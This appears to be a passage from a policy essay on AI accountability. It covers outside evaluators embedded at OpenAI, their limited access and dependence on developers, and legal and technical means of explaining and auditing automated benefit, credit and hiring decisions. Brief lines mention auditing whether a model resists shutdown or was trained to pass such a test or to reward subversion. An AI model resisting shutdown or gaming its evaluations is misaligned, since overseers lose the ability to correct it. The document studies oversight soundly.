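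Conversations and internal messages matter because a reviewer often does not know what to ask for. In Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the Horizon affair, someone had written down the problem years before outsiders saw it. A reviewer of the benefits office might test the model thoroughly and never learn that the office's director had received a memo about the 30-day rule. If the office chose which clerks the reviewer could interview, it could leave out the one who wrote the memo.

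Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

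According to thezvi, OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to a reviewer. Thezvi also objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. The study Transluce hopes to carry out in 2027 would come closest to doing so.

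The reviewers themselves want more access. METR wrote in October that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo also considers employee-level access, including access to records that a developer might prefer to hide, necessary for a truly independent assessment. The article gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety organisation: if a model does well in a test of whether it resists shutdown, only somebody with the training data and logs can find out whether its developer trained it to pass.

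OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Reviewers can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and request a company statement about anything they learn informally. Apollo called its own agreement an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

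The critics are right that this is less access than an employee has, since an engineer at OpenAI does not need approval to ask a colleague a question. But it may be enough to check some of the agreed claims. To check whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo mainly needs the training data, the rewards and the intermediate models, and it will get many of these. The restrictions are more serious for problems outside the agreed list. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that if OpenAI withholds the supporting evidence, other experts may be unable to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

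### Reviewers who depend on the company

OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer to pay all its outside assessors, and it said that no payment depended on the results. METR does not accept such payments, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models during the Hugging Face investigation. They could not have analysed so many records in six days without similar access. The company under review therefore supplied the computing power, which is one of the resources that Goyal and colleagues varied.

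Even reviewers who take no money depend on developers to invite them back. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR similarly acknowledged that in its risk report it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and had avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In both cases the reviewers stood by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing these pressures, but outsiders cannot judge how much the pressures changed the reports.

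Commercial ties can be closer than this. According to thezvi, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, and in September 2026 it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to provide them. The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture, a dedicated Accenture practice built around Claude, and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture has far more staff than a small nonprofit and probably depends less on any single developer's goodwill. But if its evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be reporting on a product their own colleagues help to sell.

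## Who must answer for a decision that nobody can fully explain?

An applicant refused by the benefits model needs a reason she can dispute. If her letter says "residence not proven" but the model counted a 45-day gap against her, she may send in a tenancy agreement that won't help. Whoever hears her appeal needs a standard to test the refusal against, and the statute provides one by requiring only that she live in the district.

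Deciding who should answer for the mistake is harder. Clerks made the old decisions, an engineer chose the files, a supplier trained the original model, the director approved its use, and another clerk signed the letter. Each of them could truthfully say that somebody else had determined the result. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) describes this division of work as normal in large organisations, where some people set the goals, others turn them into criteria, and others apply the criteria to cases. They depend on explanations from one another. A clerk who doesn't know how the model treats gaps can't tell whether it has allowed for an applicant's stay in hospital, so she can't sensibly decide when to overrule it.

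The people who profit from a model may have little to lose from its errors. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a prisoner who serves extra years because someone mistyped an entry in a complicated risk score, while the company that sells the score is unaffected.

### Using a model that people can read

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that organisations should not use an unreadable model for a serious decision if a readable one works as well. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 facts about the person. A program called CORELS learned a much shorter model from court data in Florida, which predicts an arrest within two years for:

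- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. CORELS finds such rules by making this total as small as possible:

share of training cases the rules get wrong + λ × number of rules

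If λ is 1%, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose two rules are wrong in 8% of cases and a third would lower this to 7.5%. Adding 1% for each rule gives totals of 10% and 10.5%, so the program keeps two rules.

Models with fewer inputs also give staff fewer chances to make mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error.

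The usual alternative is to keep the complicated model and explain it with a surrogate, a simpler formula fitted to its answers. Rudin objects that the surrogate can't match the model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the model. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one applicant in ten. As an example of a surrogate that gives the wrong reason, she cites the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS and accused COMPAS of racial bias. She argues that COMPAS may depend only on facts such as age and criminal record, which were correlated with race in the data.

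Rudin proposes a rule against selling an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would make sellers report how accurate the readable methods were, which would at least force them to try those methods. Her later statement to the US Senate, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, limits the claim about simple models to data that fit in a spreadsheet, such as a credit history. Images, speech and ordinary text benefit from complex models.

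The benefits model reads whole files, so it falls on the wrong side of that line. Clerks could enter the gap, the number of addresses and the missing documents in a table, and the office could fit a short model to it. Many offices lack the time and expertise for this, and anything the clerks left out of the table could not count in the applicant's favour. A readable model trained on the old decisions would still contain the 30-day rule, but as text that the applicant's lawyer could compare with the statute.

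The proposal's condition of equal accuracy is weaker than it looks. Strandburg describes a project to decide which pneumonia patients needed urgent care. A neural network did very well in tests, and a readable model trained on the same data did somewhat worse. When doctors read the second model, they noticed that it treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma are at high risk, but hospitals had routinely sent them to intensive care, so most had recovered. The network had presumably learned the same mistake. Comparing accuracy on those data would have favoured the network, because the test cases contained the misleading pattern too.

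### Proving that the procedure was followed

Even if the office published its model, the applicant would not know whether the office had used it on her claim. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) starts from this problem. It adds that publishing the source code would reveal little about what a model has learned, and that some secrecy is reasonable. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would avoid them.

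They want organisations to prove what they call procedural regularity, which has four parts:

- The office applied the same policy to everyone.
- It fixed and recorded the policy before it knew who the applicants would be.
- A reviewer can reproduce each decision from the policy and the applicant's file.
- Nobody with an interest in the result controlled any random choice.

For the second part, the office would seal the model with a cryptographic commitment, much as the contractor seals its training records in ReplayAudit. It would publish a short string computed from the model, for example in an official gazette, and keep the model and an opening key secret. If the applicant sued a year later, the office would give the model and the key to the court, which could check that they match the published string.

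The fourth part matters a great deal for language models, because they usually draw their answers at random. Suppose the benefits model refuses a clerk's friend in 73% of draws. If the clerk runs the file five times, the chance of at least one "grant" is 1 − 0.73^5, or 79%, and he can keep that answer and delete the others. Kroll and colleagues discuss the same trick in connection with the American visa lottery, whose operator could rerun the draw until its favored applicants won. A reviewer who saw only the final run would find nothing wrong. The office therefore needs a source of random numbers that its own staff can't choose or redraw.

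These methods have to be built into the system from the start, because they work much less well when added later. An office could also publish a string that matches nothing, or refuse to hand over the model and key, so somebody needs the power to punish it. Kroll and colleagues accept that a regular procedure can still be a bad one. Robodebt's averaging would probably have passed, because the department applied the same unlawful calculation to everyone.

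### Explaining a rule when it is made

Strandburg thinks the debate has focused too much on the person refused. Explanations also matter earlier, when an organisation decides what its rule will be. An American federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule with its reasons and data, consider comments from the public, and answer the major criticisms in the final version. A court can later overturn the rule if the reasoning is poor. This gives officials a motive to find the weak points first, and writing out the reasons helps them do so.

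The model learned the 30-day rule in training, so nobody proposed it. If the director had, somebody would probably have asked about people in hospital or between tenancies. But people in the office made many choices that they can explain in ordinary language: which parts of the decision to automate, what the model's answer is supposed to measure, which facts it receives, and how clerks should combine its answer with other evidence. They can also record where the training files came from and how they tested the model.

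Problems often start with these choices. A judge may want to know whether a defendant would commit a serious crime, but the available data record arrests for any crime. The benefits office made a similar substitution when it treated the clerks' past decisions as correct. A former clerk who read about that choice could have warned the office before the first automated refusal.

Strandburg would have agencies publish the choices as part of the rule, keep information about data and tests in the official record, and refuse confidentiality clauses that prevent either. The training files should usually stay private. She does not want to ban models that nobody can interpret. If the law required a complete account of how every possible case would be decided, agencies and courts might decide that the explanation requirements did not apply to models.

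Her approach depends on people willing to read the proposals. Many studies have found that few individuals comment on proposed rules, although campaign groups can build up expertise. As she admits, readers can find blind spots in a written rule by reasoning about it, which they can't do with a learned one. A commenter who knew only that the office had used 50,000 old files might never think of address gaps.

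### Are human decisions any easier to explain?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold models to a standard that people could not meet. People are often mistaken about their own motives. Shoppers who chose stockings by their position, for example, were wrong about why they chose them, and a loan officer may be swayed by how well an applicant dresses. We still accept the reasons people give. If Mary stays home on a Saturday because she is saving for a house, we don't ask what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of a model should likewise briefly state the considerations that mattered, and that a technical account of its internal workings would usually be less useful.

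They criticise a House of Lords committee, which concluded in 2018 that systems with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be used until they can fully explain their decisions. In their view, this would keep the best tools out of the areas that could gain most from them. Strandburg cites one estimate of the possible benefit, from a 2017 study which calculated that a learned model could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 42% without an increase in crime.

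Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the argument it opposes into two steps. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, demanding more transparency from them is a mistake. The second step seems weaker to me, and Strandburg's essay contains a good reply to it.

Courts require officials to give reasons because people make mistakes and their thinking is hidden from others. A judge's written reasons need not be an accurate record of her thoughts, but a higher court can test them against the law and the evidence. A model that gives no reasons lacks this safeguard.

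In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh go further and defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations. One possible reason is scale. A model applies its rule to every claim in the district, while a clerk with a strange rule affects only the files he handles, and his colleagues may decide differently.

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, think we wrongly believe that we understand how other people decide. This may be another reason people demand less from human decision-makers.

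Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues accept in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that models can be opaque, but argue that discrimination by a model can be easier to prove than discrimination by a manager. An investigator can examine the training data, check what the designers told the model to predict, and change one input to see how the output changes. This works only if the law makes organisations keep the records and hand them over. A post on an LSE blog similarly argues that a computer system can be much easier to review than a team of bureaucrats.

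The tests with matched claims support this view as it applies to finding a rule. They are less help to the applicant, who has no access to the model and receives only one letter. Zerilli and colleagues are also rather optimistic in expecting bias that comes from data to be easier to correct than human prejudice. Training on data changes a model's weights, and the experiments on unlearning suggest that better data may not remove what the model learned from the old data.

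### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put her case to a human and contest the result. Article 15 lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation, because the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a non-binding introductory passage.

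The EU's Court of Justice has answered much of the question. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender had refused a German woman a loan after a credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency said it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender did not know how the agency had calculated the score. A supplier whose model effectively decides benefit claims would probably also have to answer for those decisions, even if a clerk signs the letters.

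*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of which data the credit agency had used and how, and that a complicated formula would not provide one. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. For the benefits applicant, that might mean explaining that a gap of 29 days would have led to a grant. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

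The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those public authorities use to assess claims for essential benefits. Such systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Trained staff must be able to overrule or stop the system, and must know that people tend to trust such systems too much. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

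The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The earlier date would apply to the benefits office. The right to an explanation covers the same class of systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Six months is also a short time to keep a log, since some Robodebt letters concerned jobs that had ended five years earlier.

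### What American law requires

American law has no general equivalent of these rights. Constitutional due process often requires government bodies to give reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

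However, the official commentary on the regulation does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and it accepts "length of residence" as a reason. An applicant given that reason would know which part of her file to check, but not that the 30-day limit existed.

Newer measures rely more on auditors. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California's AB 1405 concerns a state register of AI auditors. At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court.

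The table matches these duties to the four questions about the 30-day rule.

| Duty | Finding the rule | Tracing the decision | Changing the rule | Confirming the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, information about the logic | Partly, from many people's answers | Yes | No | Only if people ask again later |
| GDPR, human review | No | No | Only the result in one case | No |
| AI Act, logs | No | Yes, while the logs exist | No | Helps to compare old and new decisions |
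| AI Act, human oversight | Only if staff notice a pattern | No | Staff can overrule or stop the system | No |
| AI Act, explanation | Partly | Yes, in outline | No | No |
| US reasons for credit refusals | Partly | Yes, in outline | No | No |
| Audits under a law or the accord | Depends on what the auditor tests | Depends on access to case records | Only if somebody must act on the findings | Only if the auditor returns |
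| Register of auditors | No | No | No | Helps people to judge who did the checking |

Most of the legal rights belong to individuals and help them trace a single decision. The last column is the weakest because none of the individual rights requires the benefits office to let an outsider retest its model after the office claims to have removed the rule.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, so its experience can show how such a mandate works. Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must examine the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity within the year before its use. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

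The central figure in the audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group / selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 70% of one group and 60% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. This ratio could reveal the unequal effect of a rule about address gaps, but it would not identify the rule, and it would miss a rule that hurt all groups equally. Because the employer needs a new audit each year, a later ratio could help confirm that a repair had worked.

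For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), a team of researchers and students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Each employer decides for itself whether its software affects decisions enough for the law to apply, so an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

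The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to find out, but it has mostly waited for complaints. The Office of the New York State Comptroller (2025), which audits public bodies, reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Candidates also have trouble complaining about software if nobody has told them an employer used it.

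The department checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply with it, publish a poor result, and keep using the tool unless another anti-discrimination law prohibits it.
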